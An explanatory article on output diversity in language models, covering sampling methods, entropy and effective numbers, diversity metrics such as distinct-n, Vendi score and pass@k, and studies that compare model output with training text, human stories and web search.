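# Output diversity in language models and how pretraining affects it

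## What output diversity is and which stages of training can change it

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers differ across many samples, by default from the same prompt. A language model writes by predicting text piece by piece, and it picks each piece partly at random, so the same question can produce many different answers. Often, though, the answers are nearly the same. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 short requests such as "Name a tree", sending each request eight times. *Oak* made up 95% of the trees and *hammer* 95% of the tools. When the request was only to pick a word, 46% of the answers were *serendipity*.

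*Oak* is a fine answer when someone wants one tree, but repeating it doesn't help someone who wants others. A writer looking for story ideas gets little from ten copies of one good idea, and a second attempt at a mathematics problem helps only if it differs from the first. Developers train models in stages, and the largest stage, pretraining, fits the model to a very large body of text. Researchers disagree about which stage reduces variety, how much of the loss is only the removal of bad answers, and whether a more varied pretrained model is a better starting point. The central questions are how much pretraining choices determine the variety that remains after later training, and how much of that variety a user can get by drawing more samples.

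### How a model draws an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

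p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

If a city's name takes three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the model names that city about 40% of the time, and the first token mostly determines which city it names.

Researchers call drawing directly from these probabilities ancestral sampling. According to *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), this method generates unbiased samples from the model's distribution. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly outputs "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Under ancestral sampling, such repetition means that the model has put most of its probability on one city.

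### Entropy and the effective number

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −ln p over all options, with each option weighted by its own probability p:

H = −Σ p ln p

The exponential of the entropy, e^H, is the effective number: how many equally likely options would have the same spread.

Suppose ten names are acceptable answers to a prompt. A model that gives each name a probability of 0.1 has an entropy of ln 10, about 2.30, and an effective number of 10. A model that gives one name a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.50 and an effective number of about 1.65. The second model can still produce all ten names, but its entropy is about the same as that of a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time.

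Banayeeanzade and colleagues apply the effective number only to acceptable answers and divide it by the total number of acceptable answers. On that scale, the even-handed model scores 1 and the lopsided one about 0.17. Long answers such as stories or essays rarely repeat word for word, so researchers need scores that compare wording or meaning instead.

### Temperature and top-p sampling

Temperature is a setting that divides every token's score u by a number t before the conversion into probabilities:

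pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

At t = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values sharpen them, and as t approaches 0 the model picks the most probable token every time. If each of the ten names is one token, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of the lopsided model's most likely name from 0.91 to 0.51 and raises the model's effective number from 1.65 to 5.8. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the effective number to 1.01.

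Raising the temperature also makes tokens that make no sense in the context more likely, and a real vocabulary holds thousands of them. Say the favourite name has probability 0.90, the other nine names have 0.01 each, and 1,000 nonsense tokens share the last 0.01 equally. At temperature 2, 63% of draws are nonsense tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found this pattern in the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where a sharp peak is followed by a long tail of mixed valid and invalid tokens, so much of the probability that leaves the peak goes to invalid tokens.

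Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, excludes the least likely tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because text sampled directly from GPT-2 tended to drift into incoherence. They blamed tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together were sampled too often. Their method sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. The size of the set changes with the context, usually between one token and a thousand, whereas the older top-k method always keeps k tokens.

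The cut can also remove good answers. With p at 0.9, only the lopsided model's most likely answer is kept, and the effective number falls to 1. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports that GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name", so a threshold of 0.95 rules out "was", which is also a good continuation. Raising the threshold readmits good and bad tokens together. On a story-writing task, Banayeeanzade and colleagues moved the cutoff from the top-ranked token down to rank 80,000. The share of kept tokens that were valid dropped sharply near the start, while the share of valid continuations that could be reached rose only slowly.

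Users of many commercial models can no longer adjust these settings. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error on Claude Opus 5. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page says the model ignores custom values, and Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* had already recommended a temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3 because lower values could cause looping or worse reasoning. Parikh requested temperature 0 from all 105 models and found that the answers of 47 varied as much as before, including those of every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Users who want more variety from such models have to change the prompt or draw more samples. Of 25 models that let users switch off reasoning before the answer, 22 gave answers closer to those of other models when it was on.

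### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is usually cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds 4.61. Mid-training then continues for a shorter time on selected data, usually with the same loss. Post-training covers all the later work of making an assistant or a reasoning model. A base model is one that has had no post-training.

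The OLMo 2 models from the research institute AI2 show the sequence in detail, because AI2 publishes the data and settings. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a run based on the one-billion-parameter version:

- **Mid-training** picks up the pretraining run at step 1,907,359 and keeps the cross-entropy loss.
- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** uses example conversations. The loss is cross-entropy again, but it counts only the assistant's tokens.
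- **Preference training** uses pairs of answers with a judgement of which is better. OLMo 2 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model on such judgements and then trains the language model to score well with it.
- **Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards** has the model answer problems, largely in mathematics, that a program can verify. Training compares the rewards within a group of sampled answers and makes the better ones more likely.

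Variety matters here because training compares the answers within a group. If they all earn the same reward, training favours none of them, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Training stages differ between models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models with an extra stage for long documents after mid-training. Some of these models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

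Each of these stages changes the model's weights, so each can change its distribution over answers. Sampling, which comes last, reshapes the probabilities that training produced without changing the weights. Parikh gives an example of how much training after the base model can matter. Two DeepSeek models, v3-0324 and v3.2, descend from the same pretraining run, but v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. DeepSeek made v3.2 with both continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two made the answers more varied.

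### KL divergence in both orders

Training losses differ in which errors they penalize heavily, and the KL divergence is the usual way to express this. It measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on the order of the two. If q is the data distribution and p is the model's, the divergence from the data to the model, Σ q ln(q/p), is large when the model gives little probability to things that the data contain, while the divergence from the model to the data, Σ p ln(p/q), is large when the model produces things that the data lack.

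Suppose the data contains each of the ten names equally often. A narrow model gives five of the names a probability of 0.2 each and the other five zero. A sloppy model gives all ten names 0.05 each and puts the remaining half of its probability on nonsense.

| | Data to model | Model to data |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow model: five names, no nonsense | infinite | 0.69 |
| Sloppy model: ten names, half nonsense | 0.69 | infinite |

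For this reason researchers call the data-to-model order mode-covering and the model-to-data order mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. In the mode-seeking order, the missing names add nothing to the sum, but the probability that moved to the remaining names increases it, and a model with only one name left would have a divergence of 2.30. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, therefore overstates a little when it describes collapse onto a single mode as free of penalty in this order.

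Pretraining minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which is the mode-covering order. Its loss, cross-entropy, equals the entropy of the data plus this divergence, a rearrangement of an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025). Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so minimising cross-entropy minimises the divergence. The same holds for SFT, with the example answers as the data.

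Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty too, but there it limits how far the model moves from a reference model, usually the one it started from. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the mode-seeking and mode-covering orders of this penalty on the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It reports better results in mathematics with the mode-seeking order and suggests this is because the mode-covering penalty kept entropy higher than was useful for the task.

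### What researchers mean by diversity

The main subject here is variation among samples for one prompt, but researchers use the word diversity in at least three other senses.

Variation across prompts is how much answers to different requests differ, for instance in how they open. Variation within one text is how little a single answer repeats itself. Holtzman and colleagues showed that GPT-2 could write the name of a Mexican university over and over when a program searched for the most probable continuation instead of sampling. Variation among models is how much the answers of separately built systems differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) distinguishes this sameness between models from the repetition within one model. A hundred models could each repeat the name of a different tree, but in Parikh's data, models that repeat themselves mostly also agree with each other. With one vote per model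 in 14 categories, the effective number of answers was 2.2, compared with 8.9 for people.

Diversity can also be lexical (variation in wording) or semantic (variation in meaning). Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, compares six studies of post-training and shows that whether it reduces diversity depends on how diversity is measured. In one of them, Guo and colleagues found that training on instructions tends to increase lexical diversity but reduce semantic diversity. Lake and colleagues found that post-training makes separate answers more alike but includes more viewpoints in each answer. Shypula and colleagues, who studied programs written by models, found less variety of wording after preference training but more variety among the programs that worked, mainly because more of them worked.

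Whether more variation is better depends on the task. Dhingra sorts tasks by their aim. Users value variation in brainstorming, but in answers to factual questions it usually means error. In safety, a model should refuse a dangerous request however the user phrases it. When a model portrays groups of people, sameness can erase minorities. One request may involve several aims. For example, someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same safe dosages every time but a wide range of treatments. A measured loss of diversity is therefore a defect only if the lost answers were good.

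### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode collapse is when a model's answers concentrate on a few of the many acceptable ones, as in the lopsided model that gives one name far more often than others. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) includes a cause in its definition, a bias towards the dominant patterns in the training data, but people also often use the term for the outcome alone, whichever stage of training produced it.

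Model collapse is the decay that occurs over generations when developers train models on text written by earlier models. Rare material disappears first. A name with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples, and if it doesn't appear, a new model trained only on those samples won't learn it. Mode collapse, by contrast, can occur in a single model that was never trained on machine-written text. It can contribute to model collapse when narrow answers from today's models enter the training data of later ones. In a deliberate case that Parikh cites, DeepSeek trained v3-0324 partly on the outputs of a related reasoning model.

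## How diversity is measured across samples

Researchers have no agreed measure of output diversity. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 papers that quantified diversity and found about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Some names, including distinct-n and Self-BLEU, covered more than one formula. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that variety of wording in the Olmo 3 models' outputs held steady or rose during post-training, while variety of meaning fell.

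### Richness, evenness and Rényi entropy

The simplest measures sort answers into kinds. Richness is the number of kinds, and evenness is how equally the answers are distributed among them. In the ten-name example, the even-handed and lopsided models have the same richness but different evenness.

Rényi entropy covers both properties. It has a setting α, called the order, which determines how much weight the common kinds get:

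H(α) = ln(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its limit there is ordinary entropy. The exponential of Rényi entropy is also an effective number. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) explains that ecologists call it the Hill number. When α = 0, rare kinds count as much as common ones, and when α is infinite, only the most common kind counts.

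| Order | Effective number | Even model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of kinds | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | exponential of ordinary entropy | 10 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 10 | 1.21 |
| ∞ | 1 / largest pᵢ | 10 | 1.10 |

Which of two models ranks as more diverse can depend on the order used. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds. In 13,000 words of text, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words than the first, but its order-2 entropy was 0.91 bits higher, an 88% rise in the order-2 effective number. Rare words had disappeared, and the most common words had become less dominant. The same pattern can appear when a model trains on human text and gets better at predicting it, so Srivastava recommends reporting several orders together with a separate measure of quality.

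Richness is also hard to estimate from a small sample. The lopsided model produces on average 2.3 of its ten names in 16 samples and 6.7 in 100. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) groups the claims in model answers by meaning and uses the order-1 effective number instead of richness or entropy. Richness ignores how often each claim occurs, and the logarithm in entropy makes ratios hard to interpret. With the effective number, a model that scores twice as high is twice as diverse.

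### Overlap in wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the share of n-grams that are different:

Distinct-n = number of different n-grams / number of all n-grams

The answers "a red oak" and "a red maple" contain six words, four of them different, so their distinct-1 score is 4/6, or 0.67. The score takes little compute and detects repeated phrases, but it falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. A model can therefore look more diverse by writing shorter answers.

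Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different tokens, N, by the number one would expect after drawing the same amount of text at random from the vocabulary:

EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

C is the total number of tokens and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the denominator is 984 for 1,000 tokens and about 29,400 for 100,000 tokens. The correction therefore barely changes the score for a few short answers but changes it greatly for large collections.

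Liu and colleagues had crowd workers rate sets of 15 replies from ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD. On film subtitles, it was only slightly higher for EAD, at 0.65 compared with 0.62. EAD still fell as Twitter posts got longer, probably because the length limit makes people pack more into each post.

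Self-BLEU compares answers in pairs. BLEU comes from machine translation and scores how far the word sequences of one text match those of another. Self-BLEU averages it over the n answers, so a high value means little variety:

Self-BLEU = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Estève and colleagues pair each answer with itself as well as with the others, so 16 answers with nothing in common still score 1/16. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

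None of these scores measures meaning. "The journey took an hour" and "We arrived after sixty minutes" mean nearly the same thing but share no words, while "The trial succeeded" and "The trial failed" mean opposite things but share most of their words.

### Distance in meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a second model computes for a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of semantic diversity is the mean distance between the embeddings e of all pairs of answers:

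D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)], summed over all pairs i < j

The cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) also divides each distance by two, so its formula gives half the value that Karouzos and colleagues would report for the same embeddings.

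Mean pairwise distance can't distinguish a few tight clusters from a wide spread. For example, if unrelated answers are a distance of 1 apart, a set of 16 answers made up of eight copies each of two unrelated answers has a mean distance of 0.53. So does a set of 16 different answers that are all 0.53 apart.

The Vendi score separates these cases. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all pairs of answers, divides it by n and computes the eigenvalues λ of the result. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and express how much of the set lies along each independent direction. The score is their effective number:

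Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all answers are identical, to n, the number of answers, when they are all unrelated. The two repeated answers have a score of 2, and the 16 different ones have a score of 7.7. The score for 16 samples cannot exceed 16, even if the model could produce more kinds of answer.

Both measures depend on the embedding model. Developers train most embedding models for search, which rewards recognising a shared topic. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so they can score as similar even when they differ in other ways. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, add that a few dimensions of an embedding can dominate the cosine similarity. They argue that nobody has validated a measure of semantic sameness on the prompts and at the scale of current studies. Using a language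 model to judge similarity doesn't solve the problem, because these models give higher ratings to text that resembles their own, and their ratings change with the wording of the request.

### Entailment and groups of meaning

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. An NLI diversity score uses the same sum or average over pairs, but replaces the distance with the classifier's output. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it. On the scale that Karouzos and colleagues use, a value above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications.

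The NLI score can detect samples that make opposite claims in similar words, but they may contradict each other because one is wrong. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the reasoning that Olmo 3's Think models normally write before an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the NLI score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 while embedding distance stayed the same. Accuracy fell, and they conclude that the models were producing more varied wrong answers.

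Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing and then takes the entropy over the groups c:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, of which six recommend walking, three recommend cycling and one recommends the bus. The effective number is 10 if every wording counts as different, but grouping the answers by meaning gives an entropy of 0.90 and an effective number of about 2.5. The result depends on how finely the program groups the answers, since "walk" and "walk along the river" could be one recommendation or two.

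### Counting only the answers that work

Gibberish can score high on any of these measures. Guo and colleagues point out that an untrained model with random weights can have high lexical diversity. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, show one model's endings for a story about a fire. At a temperature of 0.25, four of the five endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, one ending was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." The endings at 1.1 are more varied, but partly because they include nonsense.

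Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, addressed this by running programs. They rewrote 108 competition problems so that each one described the input but left the purpose of the program open. For each problem they drew 32 programs from a model and ran them on the same test inputs. A program was valid if it ran on every input without an error and returned a result. Two valid programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. The score for K programs is:

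Diversity = number of different valid behaviours / K

One study tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and versions with different post-training. Preference-trained models varied less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by 0.83 standard deviations in wording and 1.30 in program structure, but produced more distinct valid programs, by 0.77 standard deviations. They differed from base models in the same directions on all three measures. The increase in distinct valid programs over SFT came mainly from models trained with reinforcement learning, and the difference between direct preference optimization (DPO) and SFT was not significant.

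The gain came from quality. Among valid programs alone, preference-trained models repeated themselves more than SFT models did. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs with 8 different behaviours, and a preference-trained model writes 20 with 12. The preference-trained model repeats itself more but still gives the user more behaviours to choose from.

This score falls as K grows, because a model has a limited number of behaviours. If the lopsided model's ten names were behaviours, the score would be about 0.15 for 16 samples and 0.07 for 100. So when the number of valid programs varied, Shypula and colleagues instead used the share of pairs that behave differently. Its expected value is 1 − Σ pᵢ², or 0.17 for the lopsided model, whatever the sample size. This is the order-2 effective number in another form.

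For stories, where no program can check the result, they had a language model rate quality and similarity from 0 to 1. The diversity of two stories was the product of their qualities and their dissimilarity:

d = V(g) · V(g′) · (1 − similarity)

Preference-trained models also scored higher on this measure, but the product d can rise without any gain in variety. If two stories both improve in quality from 0.5 to 0.9 while their similarity stays at 0.5, d rises from 0.125 to 0.405.

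Karouzos and colleagues compute mean embedding distance once for all answers and once for only the correct ones. The first value can drop because fewer answers are wrong, while a drop in the second means that the correct answers have become more alike. The second value can be computed only for problems with at least two correct answers, so for a weak model it may cover only the easier problems.

### Pass@k

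Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

"n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. With 10 samples, 1 correct and k = 5, there are 252 groups of five, and 126 of them leave out the correct answer. The pass@5 estimate is therefore 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. The estimator is unbiased because it averages over every group of five samples. The more obvious method, computing 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 from the 10% success rate, gives estimates that are too low on average.

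Pass@k depends on both accuracy and variety. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 5 the first reaches 0.97 while the second stays at 0.5. This difference comes from variety, but a model that repeats the same correct answer to each problem has no variety and still scores 1 at every k.

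Models with similarly high pass@k can also differ greatly in first-attempt accuracy. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of problems at the first attempt and the final Think model solved 93%, but with 16 attempts both reached between 94% and 97%. Pass@k measures coverage, meaning whether at least one of k samples is a good answer, and doesn't count how many different good answers there are.

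### Data with one continuation per prompt

All the measures so far need several answers to the same prompt, but a training text usually supplies only one continuation of a given passage. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, use conditional entropy instead, which is the uncertainty about the continuation Y that remains once the opening X is known:

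H(Y | X) = H(X, Y) − H(X)

Simple counting doesn't work here. If every opening in a sample occurs once, the two terms on the right are equal and the result is zero, however varied the continuations are. Wu and Farnia therefore treat similar openings as partly the same. They build one table of similarities between openings, K_X, and another between continuations, K_Y, and compute:

H(Y | X) = S(K_X ∘ K_Y / n) − S(K_X / n)

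S is the eigenvalue entropy from the Vendi score, and ∘ means multiplying the tables entry by entry. If all openings are identical, the second term is zero and the exponential of the result is the ordinary Vendi score of the continuations. If all openings are unrelated, the two terms cancel and the measure can't detect diversity in the continuations. In practice, the openings fall between these extremes. Wu and Farnia used openings of three to five tokens and continuations of two to four.

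The score depends on which prompts count as similar, and unlike ordinary conditional entropy, it isn't an average of separate values for each prompt. Small samples give scores that are too low, so the model and the training text need equal numbers of prompt-continuation pairs. Distinct-n would be easier to compute on the same continuations, but it ignores the prompts and so mixes variety in the continuations with variety in the prompts.

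### How the scores compare with human judgement

Tevet and Berant ran an early test of whether automatic scores match what people mean by diversity. In the first part, models wrote sets of replies at different temperatures. Distinct-n tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 across three tasks, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for the ratings. In the second part, crowd workers wrote five replies with different content and then rephrased one reply five times.

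| Rank correlation with content diversity | Story endings | Dialogue replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

People were better than every automatic score at recognising differences in content. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature had mostly changed the form of the text, which is why n-gram scores tracked temperature so well. But in pilot tests, people gave low diversity ratings to varied but low-quality sets, and they had trouble judging more than ten replies at once.

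The models in that test were from 2019 or earlier, but the problem remains. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with ratings of meaning and did not correlate significantly with ratings of form. The same embedding model reached 0.61 when it matched the answers sentence by sentence, and even BLEU reached 0.54. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but raters gave it only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

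Qiu and colleagues applied 25 measures of similarity, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style, to fifteen open models released between 2024 and 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Looking only at embedding similarity would miss this split, because the embedding distance between models fell by 10% while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. Model size and design also changed over these years, so the trends have no single known cause.

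Diversity measures tend to agree when a difference is large. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares repeated answers from one model with answers from different people, in 13 languages. The model answers were more alike in every language, whether similarity was measured with any of three embedding models or by counting shared four-character sequences.

### Settings to check before comparing studies

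Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, Shypula and colleagues 32, and Qiu and colleagues at least 30, so Vendi scores and counts of kinds from these studies are not directly comparable. Guo and colleagues drew one answer per prompt and measured variety across prompts rather than among answers to the same prompt.

Lower sampling temperatures can exaggerate a difference in diversity between models. At a temperature of 1, the even model's effective number is 6 times that of the lopsided model, and at 0.6 it is almost 10 times. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, while Qiu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 with top-p at 0.9. The recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0, but Karouzos and colleagues tested all models at 0.6 to compare them under equal conditions, so someone who uses each model as recommended would see a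 different gap.

Measured diversity depends on the length of the text. In Srivastava's experiment, the number of different words fell by 24% when every text was cut to 13,000 words, and by 43% when the texts were cut only to the longest length they shared. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by computing distinct n-grams on a random sample of 40,000 each time. Results also depend on whether a study includes the reasoning that some models write before answering. Karouzos and colleagues scored only the final answers.

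Differences in prompt format make it harder to compare the diversity of base and chat models. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers often put a few example answers in the prompt, which can influence what the model writes. Chat models receive prompts in a fixed template, which can itself reduce diversity (Yun and colleagues, cited in Karouzos and colleagues). Qiu and colleagues gave base models three examples and later versions none, so they use the base models only as a reference point and draw their conclusions about training stages from SFT onwards.

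## Model output compared with training text, human writing and web search

A diversity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. An effective number of 10 is low if people give 50 different good answers to the same question, but high if only 12 good answers exist. Researchers have compared model output with the model's training text, human writing, web search results and the output of other models. Only the comparison with training text gives direct evidence about pretraining, because the other studies mostly tested models after post-training.

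### Training text

Most developers keep their pretraining data secret, but three families of open models allow a comparison between model output and training text. OLMo was trained on the Dolma corpus, and Pythia and GPT-Neo were trained on The Pile. Wu and Farnia took the first few tokens of paragraphs from each corpus and had the models continue them. They measured the diversity of 20,000 model continuations and the 20,000 original ones with conditional entropy, converted into an effective number.

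| | Training text | Ancestral sampling | Top-p at 0.9 | Always the most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia 1B | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |

Under ancestral sampling, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, OLMo's effective number is 12% below that of the training text, and the other two models' are 8% below. All three are base models, so the gap exists before any post-training. The gap is too large to be sampling noise, since the standard deviation over five evaluations was below 1 in every case.

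The last column is a baseline for the others. A program that always picks the most probable token produces exactly one continuation for each opening, so an ordinary conditional entropy would be zero and the effective number would be 1. OLMo scores 219 because the measure treats similar openings as partly the same, and so counts some of the differences between openings as variety in the continuations. If 219 is taken as the bottom of the scale, OLMo's ancestral samples are about two thirds of the way to the training text, and those of Pythia and GPT-Neo about three quarters. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that gaps of 8% and 12% understate the difference in diversity between the samples and the training text.

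Each opening in this test had only three tokens and each continuation two, so a typical item might be "The city council" followed by "voted to". Wu and Farnia ran another test with openings of 8 to 32 tokens and continuations of 16 to 64. In that test, the training text scored higher than every kind of model output for all three models and all nine combinations of lengths.

With 32 tokens of opening and 16 of continuation, however, ancestral samples came within 2% of the training text. The measure could show little difference at those lengths, because even output with a single continuation per opening came within 4% of the training text. OLMo's gap was about half as large as the gap for single-continuation output in all nine combinations, so more context did not appear to close it.

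The models had less context than the people who wrote the corpus text. The corpus paragraphs came from anywhere in a document, and their writers were continuing whatever came before, whereas the models saw only the opening tokens.

Missing context alone should not make a model's output narrower. Without the earlier text, "The city council" could come from a news report or a novel, and an ideal model would spread its probability over both in the same proportions as the corpus. But the model also can't tell that the tokens begin a paragraph in the middle of a document. If it treats them as the start of a document or a fragment of a sentence, it predicts a different set of texts from the one in the comparison, and that set could be more or less varied. Nor can it tell from three tokens that Wu and Farnia kept only paragraphs with at least 500 characters and three sentence endings.

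The experiment therefore shows clearly that these models' output is less varied than the corpus in this set-up, but it is weaker evidence that pretraining failed to capture the corpus's variety. A stricter test would also give the model the preceding text. Wu and Farnia also found the gap in larger models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, though all of these are small by current standards.

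They also propose a correction that needs no retraining. For each opening, they draw ten continuations and shift weight towards the less common kinds, while keeping the opening's total weight fixed. In a separate test on OLMo, this raised the effective number from 366 to 377. Because the method only reweights the ten continuations, it can't restore a kind that is missing from them.

### Human stories

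People mostly use chat models, whose training text is rarely available, so human writing is the next best standard. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) used 44 story ideas from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post ideas and others write stories. For each idea, they chose two human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. The stories had to be posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the first was unlikely to have influenced the second. Ten models then wrote two stories for each idea.

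Because a story's creativity is difficult to score, D K and Hatzel instead asked which of two candidate stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. Two human readers judged each of 100 such sets and agreed 86% of the time. When the reference came from one model and the candidates were a human story and a story from a different model, readers chose the model's story 91% of the time. When the reference was a human story, they still chose a model's story over the other human story 73% of the time, although there were only 11 such sets.

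To cover all ten models, D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 summarise each story's themes, actions and outcomes, then compared embeddings of the summaries. This method agreed with the human readers 82% of the time. They used it on 53,240 sets of stories to measure each source's self-similarity rate, which is how often a story was more similar to another story from the same source than to one from a different source. The rate was between 80% and 90% for most of the larger models, 73.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 30.8% for people.

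A rate below 50% means that a human story usually resembles a model's story more than another person's. This would happen if models write something close to the average story, because such a story is closer to most human stories than those stories are to each other. D K and Hatzel interpret the largest models' results this way. They also compared human stories with those of small Olmo 3 models alone, using GPT-5 as the judge and keeping only its most confident answers. The human rate in that comparison was 50%, which fits their view that the small models' stories are unlike human stories in general. The human rate was 6.8% against the closed frontier models and Kimi K2.5.

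The human rate compares two different people, while a model's rate compares two runs of one system. One author who wrote two stories from the same idea might also repeat themselves, so the study doesn't show that a model is less inventive than a single writer. The results are still relevant to what readers will find if many people get their stories from a few models. The rates also depend on which other sources are in the comparison.

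Xu (2025) found a similar contrast in plots. Stories that models write from one prompt often repeat the same combinations of plot elements, while human stories are more distinctive.

### Web search

For factual topics, it is useful to compare model output with what people would read if they didn't ask a chatbot. *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, compares 27 chat models with Google search on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests on every topic. Another model split the answers into 70 million separate claims, and a classifier grouped the claims that implied each other. The score is the effective number of groups per topic, so it measures variety across different requests rather than across repeated answers to one request.

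To make the comparison fair, the researchers cut the samples for each topic down to the same estimated level of completeness rather than the same number of claims. A few hundred claims may include nearly everything a repetitive model would produce, but only a small part of what a varied one would. The researchers estimated completeness mainly from the share of claims that occurred only once. If 10% of the claims in a sample occur only once, the next claim has about a 10% chance of being new, and the sample is about 90% complete.

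The search results, taken from the top 40 pages for each topic, had an average effective number of 3,110. GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, had 2,621. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 16% less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison but keeps the first figure, reporting that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information. The true gap is probably larger than either figure, because the search samples were less complete than the models' samples.

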